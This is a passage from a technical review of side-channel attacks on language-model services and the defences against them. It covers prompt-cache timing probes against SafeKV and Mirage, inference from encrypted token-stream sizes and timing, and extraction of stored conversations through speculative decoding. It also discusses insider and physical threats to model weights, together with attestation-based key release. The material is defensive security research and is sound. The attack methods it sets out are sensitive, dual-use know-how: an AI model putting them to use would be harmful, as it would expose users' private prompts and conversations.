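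SafeKV's protection depends on how accurately it identifies private text. The fixed rules were right less than 40 percent of the time. The small model reached about 97 percent on ordinary prompts, but dropped to roughly 50 percent when the sensitivity depended on a long context. DeepSeek-R1 raised this to over 90 percent, but the main model is used only when the small model's confidence is low, so it doesn't correct the small model's confident mistakes. A product plan or an unpublished legal argument may be sensitive without containing personal details, and the rules can catch such text only if the operator knows which words to look for.

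As a backstop, SafeKV watches how customers use each shared entry and makes it private again if the pattern looks like probing. It calculates

$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\text{number of different users}}{\text{number of hits}}.$$

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what counts as suspicious. One passage treats a high ratio as the warning sign if an entry used to have a single user, while another treats a low ratio as a sign of repeated probing. Both patterns could indicate an attack, but an operator would need to know which one the software acts on. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV defeated the attacker in over 94 percent of measurement periods on average, so some leakage remained.

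### Delaying replies to suspicious requests

A provider can also delay cache hits so they look like misses. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing time, although users would lose the faster replies. Chu and colleagues object that the delay would have to match the slowest misses to be safe, which would remove most of the benefit of caching.

Mirage applies the delay only when somebody appears to be guessing. Yan and Zhang start from the fact that one hit or miss carries at most one bit of information. If a secret contains $H$ bits and each measurement reveals at most $C$, an attacker needs at least about

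$$k \geq \frac{H}{C}$$

measurements. A secret with ten billion equally likely values contains about 33 bits, so even a perfect strategy would take 34 yes-or-no answers, and real attacks need far more because most guesses are wrong. The attacker therefore has to send many different continuations of the same opening. Mirage counts them.

Each new continuation of a sensitive opening adds 1 to the sender's score, which shrinks by 0.5 percent per second. A score above 1 triggers the delay. The first request gets a fast reply, but a second one moments later brings the score to almost 2, and the score then takes about 138 seconds without further requests to fall back to 1. While the delay is on, Mirage holds back every reply, whether it is a cache hit or a miss, until about 97 percent of recent misses would have arrived. It delays all the later tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the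 first would make the rest arrive in a burst that reveals the delay. The processor keeps working at full speed throughout.

Yan and Zhang compared Mirage with the other defences on the same three models. The ranges show the lowest and highest success rates across the models.

| Defence | EarlyBird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak | Typical time to first token for harmless public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
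| None | 6.2–92.4% | 0–59.4% | 67.6–81.8% | Baseline |
| Separate caches | 0.5–1.0% | 0% | 0% | 44–46% longer on the largest model |
| Cache salts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44–46% longer on the largest model |
| SafeKV | 0.5–2.0% | 0% | 0% | About the same |
| Mirage | 0–0.2% | 0–0.4% | 0% | Within 1.5% |

The small percentages for separate caches must come from lucky guesses, because there was nothing to detect. Most of the differences among the defences are no larger than these percentages. On a sensitive prompt, Mirage replied to a first visit in 150 milliseconds and to a suspected attacker in 418. At high load, it also completed about 1.6 times as many requests as a server with separate caches, which had to process the same prompt openings repeatedly.

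The comparison understates how much Mirage could slow honest users. Yan and Zhang measured the delay for an honest user who made a single request, but a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient's record would also trigger it. An ordinary conversation would too if the system counts each new turn as a new continuation, as the published description implies. Many honest users of sensitive material would then wait about as long as they would with separate caches.

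Attackers with many accounts are another problem for Mirage, which combines the scores of all anonymous users but keeps a separate score for each logged-in user. Someone who registered 467 accounts could apparently try each of EarlyBird's candidates once without any delay. The threat model allows for multiple accounts, so this is a gap in the design unless the provider limits registrations by other means.

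Yan and Zhang's proof limits the leak to a quantity that they have to estimate by experiment, though they call the defence provable. With 20 measurements per guess, their classifier scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and they conclude from this that a measurement reveals at most 0.06 bits. But, as they note elsewhere, a classifier can only show the minimum size of a leak, since a better one might find more. A classifier that also used the time gaps between later tokens scored up to 0.63 on the largest model.

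Delays are also useless if the service tells customers how many tokens came from its cache, as Groq did in Fahey's tests. A provider that discounts cached text can hardly avoid reporting this number if its bills are to be honest. Separate caches are safer for such a service, though they require extra computing.

### How providers divide their caches now

Fahey writes that most providers have separated prompt caches by account or organisation since the Stanford audit. OpenAI states that organisations do not share prompt caches. Within an organisation, a developer can attach a different key to each customer's requests, and OpenAI's current guide recommends this to help stop customers from probing one another's prompts.

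It is less clear how complete that protection is. The guide says in one place that keys separate the reuse of cached results, but mostly describes them as separating the counts of cached tokens on customers' bills. It also warns that a discount for cached text does not guarantee a faster reply. Separate counts would stop customers from detecting cache hits on their bills, but would stop a timing attack only if the server also did not reuse results across keys. Fahey considered an earlier version of the key only a hint about where to send a request. Nobody appears to have published a timing test of the current version.

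Anthropic's early guide, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, said the company isolated caches between organisations. The separation may since have become finer. Clawdemy's third-party course notes, *Cheatsheet*, list isolation by workspace (a subdivision of an organisation's account) on Anthropic's own service and Microsoft Foundry, and by organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic lets customers restrict an access key to a single workspace. If the notes are right, a company could separate its legal and sales departments' caches by giving each department its own workspace, but only on some of the platforms that sell the same model.

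How long a provider keeps an entry also limits how long an attacker has to find it. According to Anthropic's current guide, entries last five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews them. OpenAI keeps entries for its recent models for at least 30 minutes and also offers a 12-hour minimum. Longer storage suits developers who reuse the same documents all day, but it also gives a curious colleague more time to test for those documents.

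The evidence on Google is out of date. Gu and colleagues detected no caching in Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024, but Google has since started discounting cached text on newer Gemini models. Their result doesn't show how Google divides its current cache.

With vLLM, the server's operator decides how widely to share the cache. The operator can give each customer a separate salt, let a whole department share one, or use none and accept the risk. Gateways have a similar choice. OpenRouter's customers can already supply their own provider keys, which restored isolation in all of Fahey's tests, but they have to know that the default setting pools them with other customers.

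## Recordings of encrypted chatbot traffic

Researchers have used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets sent between a user and a chatbot service to work out what a conversation was about and, in some cases, to reconstruct parts of the answer, without decrypting the packets. An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi network can record this traffic, and someone with access to the data centre's network equipment could record many users at once. Separate prompt caches stop one customer from timing another's prompts, but they don't prevent these attacks. The attacks don't expose model weights, which never cross this connection.

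### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides a message's contents but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe the relation as

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If a chatbot sent its whole answer at once, an observer would learn only the total length. Most chatbots instead stream the answer, sending each token as soon as the model has produced it, so that the user can start reading. The observer then gets a separate size for each token, and the intervals between messages show how quickly the model produced them.

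Suppose every message carries 100 bytes of overhead, and a user who describes a rash gets the five-token reply "You may have shingles."

| Token | Characters, including the space before it | Encrypted size in bytes | Time since the previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 3 | 103 | – |
| may | 4 | 104 | 30 ms |
| have | 5 | 105 | 31 ms |
| shingles | 9 | 109 | 30 ms |
| . | 1 | 101 | 29 ms |

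The observer subtracts 100 from each size and gets the sequence 3, 4, 5, 9, 1. This isn't enough to identify the answer, because "She can rest tomorrow." produces the same sequence. A longer answer gives the observer more evidence, since each sentence has to make sense after the one before it. The overhead is also easy to find on a real service. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured a constant 102 bytes per message on DeepSeek's chatbot.

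### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. They gave it context from other sentences in the answer, which ruled out many candidate sentences. They also trained it on the target chatbot's writing style, because a sentence that fits the lengths is more likely to be right if it also sounds like the chatbot.

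The team tested the attack on ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, in both browser and API traffic. They reconstructed 29 percent of the answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a later paper on finding unauthorised AI software in companies, gives 27 and 53 percent for the same work. An answer counted as reconstructed if it was at least 50 percent similar to the original, according to Zhang and colleagues, who adopted the same criterion.

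Several companies changed their services afterwards. Cloudflare, which sells network and AI services, added a string of random length to each streamed token, as Weiss and colleagues had proposed. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI and others padded the messages of their web chatbots. OpenAI's API had put exactly two tokens in each message, but it began to vary the number. This defeated the token-length attack, which had relied on the fixed pairs, although the team could only guess that OpenAI had intended that.

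### Recognising a topic on 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one chosen topic. This is a less ambitious goal than reconstructing text, but it might still be possible when a service sends several tokens at once.

Their topic was the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to every model they tested. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They also added spaces at random places in the prompts so that cached results wouldn't speed up the repeated questions.

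They trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded sizes and intervals: a decision-tree method, a recurrent neural network and a small adapted language model. They trained each classifier on 80 versions of the money-laundering question and tested it on the other 20, so it had to recognise answers to wordings it had never seen.

The score they report combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The score is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and the researchers put guessing at 50 percent. This selection shows the best result among the three classifiers for each type of signal:

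| Model and host | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| Grok 2, xAI | 98.8% | 72.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
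| Nova Lite, Amazon | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98 percent and 17 above 97 percent. (The paper's text says 17 scored above 98 percent, which doesn't match its own results.)

Message sizes were usually enough when a service sent about one token per message, and adding timing made little difference. For Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, sizes and timing each gave a score of about 80 percent alone and 91 percent together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing was more useful than size. Padding messages would therefore probably protect Gemini's users less than Mistral's.

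The researchers collected about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and all three classifiers kept improving as they were trained on more of them. Changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, had no clear effect on the attack.

The test covered only single questions on one topic. Randomly chosen Quora questions probably include few about tax fraud or banking law, so the results don't show whether the classifier could distinguish money laundering from closely related subjects. Real conversations also have several turns, which McDonald and Bar Or expect to make the attack easier.

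### One conversation in 10,000

Very few people ask a chatbot about any particular sensitive topic, so even a low rate of false alarms can bury the right conversations among wrong ones. Suppose that one conversation is about the target topic and 10,000 others are not. If the classifier catches a share $r$ of target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, its precision is roughly

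$$\frac{r}{r + 10{,}000 f}.$$

With $r$ at 50 percent, the result depends almost entirely on the false alarms:

| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 83% |

A classifier that is right about 99 percent of ordinary conversations would thus be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

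McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision at this ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, they report 100 percent precision when the classifier caught 20 percent of the target conversations, and for eight of those, precision stayed at 100 percent when it had to catch 50 percent. For Claude 3 Haiku, precision was 100 percent when the classifier caught 5 percent of the target conversations, but only 1.2 percent when it caught 20 percent.

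These estimates come from a much smaller test than the ratio suggests. For four models, precision fell from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when recall rose from 20 to 50 percent. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce the 10.5 percent figure. A reported precision of 100 percent therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 background conversations. By a common rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 in 2,340, or 0.13 percent. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, and a classifier that caught a fifth of the targets would have a precision of only 1.5 percent.

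In a blog post about the research, Microsoft acknowledges that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount of test data. It also says there that a government or internet provider "could reliably identify" users who ask about a sensitive topic. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, but doesn't rule it out either.

The attack could still do harm with low precision. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an observer could narrow 10,000 people to about ten, and a government might be willing to investigate all ten. Repeated observations would also help the observer. If the initial odds are 1 to 10,000 that a user asks about the topic in every conversation rather than in none, one flag raises them to 1 to 20, given the same false-alarm rate and a recall of 50 percent. A second flag in the next conversation raises them to 25 to 1, provided the errors are independent.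 Often they won't be, since a tax accountant, for example, might ask innocent questions every day that resemble the target topic.

### How speculative decoding adds a signal

In the shingles example, the messages left the server at nearly regular intervals. Speculative decoding makes the timing less regular, because the main model can accept several drafted tokens in one pass, up to the first mistake. Predictable text therefore comes out several tokens at a time, faster than surprising text.

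Suppose that after "You" a small model drafts "may have a". The main model accepts the first two tokens and replaces the third with "shingles". If the service sends all three together, the observer sees messages of 103, 118 and 101 bytes. If it sends each token separately, the observer sees three messages arrive almost at once, with a pause before and after. Either way, the observer can tell that the tokens were produced in groups of one, three and one. Padding every token to the same length wouldn't hide this, because a message with three padded tokens is still longer than a message with one.

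In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the timing of encrypted traffic from open-source systems to tell, with over 90 percent precision, whether a user was asking for, say, medical advice or coding help. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. An active attacker could also recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from messages, though the researchers report this only for open-source systems. Zhang and colleagues call such results coarse-grained and tried to infer finer topics, such as the type of clause a legal question concerns.

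Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes to identify individual questions. They chose 50 medical questions and assumed that the attacker knew all of them. The attacker asked the chatbot each question up to 30 times, recorded the pattern of sizes and trained a classifier. The team then tested it on five new recordings of each question.

| Method of drafting tokens | Main model | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
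|---|---|---|---|
| REST: finds similar text in a store of past conversations | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD: uses a smaller model | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE: reuses word sequences from earlier output | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE: predicts from the model's internal representations | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. Temperature mattered here because a higher setting makes the model's answers to the same question vary more, so the recordings resemble one another less. Recognising a broad topic, as in *Whisper Leak*, doesn't depend on getting nearly the same answer twice.

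Knowing the exact questions made the attack much easier. When the team reworded the questions for the test, accuracy was at most 40 percent for REST and about 20 percent for BiLD and LADE. In another experiment, the attacker trained a classifier on questions about 50 common diseases without knowing what users would ask. The classifier then named a disease with similar symptoms in 23 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for random choices from the same list. This test is probably the most realistic, although its users asked only about diseases.

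The EAGLE experiment ran on a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Wei and colleagues also tried a timing attack modelled on the one by Carlini and Nasr. It identified only 14.4 percent of the questions, and 6.4 percent when they simulated a busy server. They treated their own attack as unaffected by load because packet sizes don't change with it. This is mostly right, but their attack combines packets that arrive within 55 milliseconds of each other, so long delays could still disrupt it.

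REST also leaked the contents of its store of past conversations. An ordinary user could see which groups of tokens arrived together and infer that those phrases were in the store. By prompting the model repeatedly, the team extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. An operator that filled such a store with customers' chats would expose those chats to other customers. This attack does not recover the model's weights either.

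### Padding, batching and injected packets

A service can disguise its traffic in three main ways. It can pad messages with extra bytes, wait and send several tokens in one batch, or inject fake packets among the real ones. The first table shows McDonald and Bar Or's tests of these defences on GPT-4o mini, where they worked less well than on most models. The scores measure how well the attack recognised the money-laundering topic from packet sizes and timing together.

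| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, later pieces |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic, no added delay |

Wei and colleagues tested padding and batching against their attack on 50 known questions:

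| Defence | Accuracy that remained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Close to guessing for LADE and BiLD, 27% to 34% for REST | About five to nine times as many bytes of text |
| Padding every message to 1,024 bytes | 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Combining the output of 20 passes | 9% for LADE, 11% for BiLD, 52% for REST | Longer waits between pieces of text |

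Fixed padding was the only defence that reduced an attack to guesswork, and it increases traffic by less than the figure of 230 suggests. That figure counts only the text, which is a few bytes per token. Real messages already carry much more than that in overhead, about 264 bytes for each group of tokens on DeepSeek's API. Even if every token were sent in its own padded message, a 500-token answer would need only about half a megabyte. But fixed padding doesn't hide when messages leave the server, so a timing attack could still work.

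Random padding is weaker because its effect partly averages out. If each of 500 tokens gets between 0 and 48 extra bytes, an observer who knows this rule can subtract the average and estimate the answer's total length with a typical error of about 14 percent. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that cumulative sizes, together with timing, explain why their attack still scored 92.9 percent.

The researchers think this defence probably makes the attack impractical, which is plausible despite this high score because a high score can still come with many false alarms. In the main experiment, an unpadded GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4 percent, but precision at the 10,000-to-1 ratio was only 2.3 percent when the classifier had to catch a tenth of the targets. Scores are comparable only within each experiment, because the main experiment and the padding test used separate recordings. With the classifier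 from the padding test, the same unpadded model scored 91.3 percent in the main experiment and 97.5 percent in the padding test.

Batching adds no data but makes the text appear less smoothly. At 30 milliseconds per token, a service that sends five tokens together would update the screen about every 150 milliseconds. If it combined 20 passes, users would wait more than half a second for each piece. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception, which they couldn't explain. The services for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent large batches but still leaked some information.

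Injecting packets does not slow the text, but its benefit varied widely. It cut the score of an attack based on packet sizes from 87.8 to 70.8 percent on Microsoft's DeepSeek-R1, but made no meaningful difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A service could combine these methods or send fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, which would hide both signals. The simplest option is to stop streaming and send the whole answer at once. In the shingles example, the observer would see a single message of 122 bytes. They would still learn the answer's length and how long it took, and the user would have to wait for the full answer before reading any of it.

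### Which providers have changed their services

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. They and Microsoft describe these changes, along with Cloudflare's earlier one:

| Provider | Reported fix | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random-length string with each token | March 2024 |
| OpenAI | Random text in a field called "obfuscation" | August 2025 |
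| xAI | Unspecified protection | August 2025 |
| Mistral | A field called "p" with a similar effect | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | The same method as OpenAI | October 2025 |

Most of this information comes from the researchers who reported the problem rather than from the providers. For OpenAI, they cite a change in the company's public software library. Microsoft says its own tests showed that the Azure fix weakens the attack enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably to reduce network traffic rather than to protect privacy.

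A provider's fix may not protect users of the many chatbots that other companies build on its API. The company's server receives the padded or batched answer, removes any padding and often streams the text to the user one token at a time. An observer between that server and the user can then see the original token lengths.

Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found only one with full protection, the official web chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These combined padding and batching, so an observer saw only a few packets of several thousand bytes each. The team attacked the other six. These are their results for five of them, where the classifier had to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics:

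| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, without a defence | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API, one to three tokens per message | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API, about two tokens per message | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Another developer's chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot on vLLM with padding upstream | 91.6% | 89.6% |

The attack worked better on the chatbot built on GPT than on GPT-4o's own API, as one would expect if the chatbot's server undoes the batching. The team set up the padded vLLM service themselves because they found few real ones to test.

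They also claim to have recovered entire conversations, with an average success rate of 95 percent. Their program finds similar conversations in the attacker's own collection, uses a language model to write text that fits the recorded lengths, and sends its guesses to the service to see whether the traffic matches. The evidence is weaker than the claim suggests, because success again required only 50 percent similarity and the medical prompts followed a fixed format. The medical prompts that the program first took from the collection already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's. For the more varied legal prompts, the attack raised that score from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

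*NetEcho* appeared in October 2025 but describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, so the team probably recorded the API traffic before the August fix. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the fixes by OpenAI, Mistral, xAI or Microsoft in 2026. In February, Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprinted the abstracts of three of the earlier studies for a wider audience but added no measurements.

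The largest new study measured open models on the researchers' own server. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and sorted the prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarising. The length of the encrypted prompt alone was enough to identify the category 52 percent of the time, where guessing would score 17 percent. Padding the answers would not hide that length. Using only the answers, and testing on prompts the classifier had never seen, the team reached 67 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7 percent for prompt categories without explaining the difference.)

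Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded traffic from groups of AI agents that call a model repeatedly while working together on a task. About 85 percent of the time, a classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing. When the team removed all information about packet sizes and data volume, the classifier was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, because the number and timing of the calls differed from task to task.

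## Controls on staff with physical access and how they are checked

Data-centre operators rely on background checks, locked doors, watchful colleagues and careful handling of encryption keys to guard against a technician standing at the server. Padding a chatbot's messages does not protect against that technician. Customers can check very little of these controls from outside.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public set of such controls. It is a first draft by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. It turns RAND's top security level into specific requirements, concentrating on those that take years to prepare. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but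 according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents. Their involvement therefore does not commit either company to the standard.

### One repair visit

Suppose a contractor comes to replace a faulty memory module in a server at such a facility. A foreign intelligence service has paid the contractor to fit an interposer during the repair.

| Step of the attack | Control that could interrupt it | How the attack might still succeed |
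|---|---|---|
| Getting a job with access | Vetting, repeated regularly | The contractor accepts the bribe after passing |
| Bringing in the device | Controlled doors, ban on wireless equipment | The device looks like an ordinary part |
| Working on the server unobserved | Locked rack, two authorised people present | The escorts do not recognise the device |
| Fitting the device | Inspection of parts, tamper detection | The sensors do not cover the memory slots |
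| Recording signals from outside the rack | Shielding | The recorder is inside the rack |
| Obtaining the key to the weights | Key released only after attestation | The device does not change the attestation report |
| Taking data out | Controlled disposal, limits on outgoing traffic | A stolen key is small enough to hide anywhere |

The first control is vetting. Under the standard, a company assigns every post to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and at the top two levels the company also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A contractor who took a bribe last month would probably still pass. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether companies need government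 help. Government vetting can fail too, as it did with the spy Ana Montes.

The contractor enters through two interlocking doors, which prevent anyone from slipping in behind someone else. Their phone stays outside, because the standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones wherever staff handle protected data. Only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter these areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read strictly, this means two cleared employees would watch the contractor even for a small job such as changing one memory module.

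Two-person work is expensive, but it makes bribery much harder. If 1% of a large workforce were corrupt and the operator paired staff at random, both members of a pair would be corrupt only about once in 10,000 pairings. Letting staff choose their own partners would undo much of this benefit, and the standard includes NIST's advice to consider rotating the pairs. Honest escorts are also of limited use if they can't tell an interposer from part of a memory module.

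The operator can avoid that problem by supplying the new module from its own stock. The standard calls for inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Repeated inspections are most useful against devices that must stay in place for a long time. If each surprise inspection had a 30 percent chance of finding a device, five would find it with a probability of

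$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

*BarraCUDA* needed ten days to record its traces on one board, whereas TEE.fail reportedly takes minutes, so an attacker seeking a key could finish and leave before the first inspection.

The standard also requires tamper protection for AI accelerators wherever they hold unencrypted data. For example, an accelerator might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. But the contractor's interposer sits under the host processor's memory, where an accelerator's sensors would probably not detect it. Thiergart and colleagues address this by requiring accelerators that stay secure even if the host is compromised. Data would arrive encrypted and only the accelerator would decrypt it, so the interposer would capture little of value. They write that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, memory isolation still depends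 on the host processor's TEE.

After the repair, somebody has to dispose of the old module. Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a disk keeps them, so an operator should destroy a failed disk or at least its decryption key. The draft standard mentions disposal only as one stage in the life of the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss a related problem with software. When a company retires a protected program because of a security flaw, it must also cancel that program's right to request keys, or an attacker could restart the old version and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

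### Shielding a rack

For racks that process the most sensitive models, the standard specifies shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Decibels are logarithmic, so this reduces a signal's power by a factor of

$$10^{100/10} = 10^{10},$$

and its strength at an antenna by the square root of that, 100,000.

The *Kraken* experiments needed 300,000 recordings to detect that a graphics card's emissions depended on a single weight. The card's signal, at roughly 2.5 gigahertz, is well within the shielding's specified range. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of the factor by which the signal weakens. If the noise at the antenna stayed the same, detection through this shielding would need $3 \times 10^{15}$ recordings, or about 95 years of recording at a million per second.

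The shielding is meant to stop attackers in the corridor, the next room or the building across the street, and does not protect against someone who has the rack open. The standard calls for shielded rooms and a filtered power supply because attackers outside the room could otherwise pick up the signal, including from the mains. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or what to do about cooling and power systems that several protected areas share.

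*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes a cheaper approach that combines inexpensive enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The author expects these measures to be enough in a guarded building if the defender can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, but bases that view on only three weeks of research. The proposal is also meant to guard against an operator that has agreed to outside monitoring and might cheat, rather than one dishonest employee.

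A leak of that size is far too slow to steal a large model's weights but easily fast enough to steal a key, so an operator that adopts the cheaper approach would have to keep its keys somewhere better protected.

### Releasing the key after attestation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for "confidential inference" aims to keep a model's weights from the company that hosts it, and users' prompts from both the host and the model's owner. The weights sit in storage in encrypted form. A key-management service holds the key and should release it only to a TEE that is running an approved program. When the server restarts after the contractor's repair, this happens:

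1. The server loads the approved program into the TEE. The program contains no secrets of its own, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
3. The key-management service checks the signature and the fingerprint. It then encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
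4. The program opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host passes these messages along but can't read the reply, because the private key never leaves the TEE. An attacker also gains nothing by copying the report to another machine, which wouldn't have the key.

Much depends on where the key-management service runs:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account with the same cloud provider | The provider may already support attestation checks | The provider, or a thief with an administrator's password, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
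| The model owner's own computer | The provider cannot change the rules | The owner must build and secure the service, and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | It is difficult to build, partly because some current TEEs have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's top two security levels as requiring the last option. Their interpretation is not fully independent, because Irregular, which lists their paper as its own, says its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.

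For especially risky models, the owner can also keep the key-management service offline until a planned restart, so that a request for the key at any other time would fail. This would suit the repair visit well, because the operator knows when the contractor is due and when the server should be back online.

An attestation report is useful only to someone who knows what the approved program does, so the design makes the source code available to everyone who relies on the program. Each of them should be able to compile the code and get a file identical to the approved program, to confirm that nobody added a hidden function.

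The design assumes that an attacker, possibly an insider, controls everything outside the TEE. It does not solve physical attacks on the TEE itself, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the risks inherited from the hardware. The contractor's interposer is passive, so the server still loads the same program and produces a valid report, and the service releases the key. If the interposer has also captured the key that signs these reports, as in TEE.fail, the attacker can forge the next one. Releasing keys after attestation is therefore a good defence against a dishonest administrator, but locks and escorts are still needed to protect against a dishonest technician.

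### What providers promise about operator access

The two main ways cloud providers' staff may reach a customer's machine are by logging in to it and by using administrative tools that can shut it down, copy it or change its security settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers restrict both, for example by not installing their own control programs inside customers' virtual machines.

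Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which designed its Nitro System to rule out operator access entirely. AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the claim in 2023. Google and Microsoft also sell confidential virtual machines, and all three companies provide "some of the guarantees" that the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design requires, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. They describe no similar contract term or outside review for Google or Microsoft. One may exist, but a customer should ask for it before treating the three products as equivalent.

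A ban on operator access mainly restrains host administrators. A contractor with an interposer doesn't need to log in, so the attack could go ahead even if the provider kept to the ban. Customers worried about technicians need a separate commitment on who may open a server and who supervises the work.

AI companies also have to make commitments, because their own staff can reach the weights. Anthropic describes confidential inference as a set of tools it "can use" to protect its models and users' data, and as one part of a broader security effort. This states an aim but does not commit Anthropic to running every Claude model inside a TEE.

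### The cost of confidential computing

Operators have often left TEEs off because they expected to lose speed, a loss Jain and colleagues put at 10 to 20 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports much smaller losses when engineers configure the software well. Its two authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in that result, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, with the same disks and models.

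| Workload | Lost throughput with protection on |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5 72B on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights, on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Very little of the loss comes from the arithmetic, which runs at full speed. Part of it comes from the commands that the host processor sends to the GPU. Encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. One test with a small model needed about 185 commands for every step of decoding, so the expected delay was

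$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}.$$

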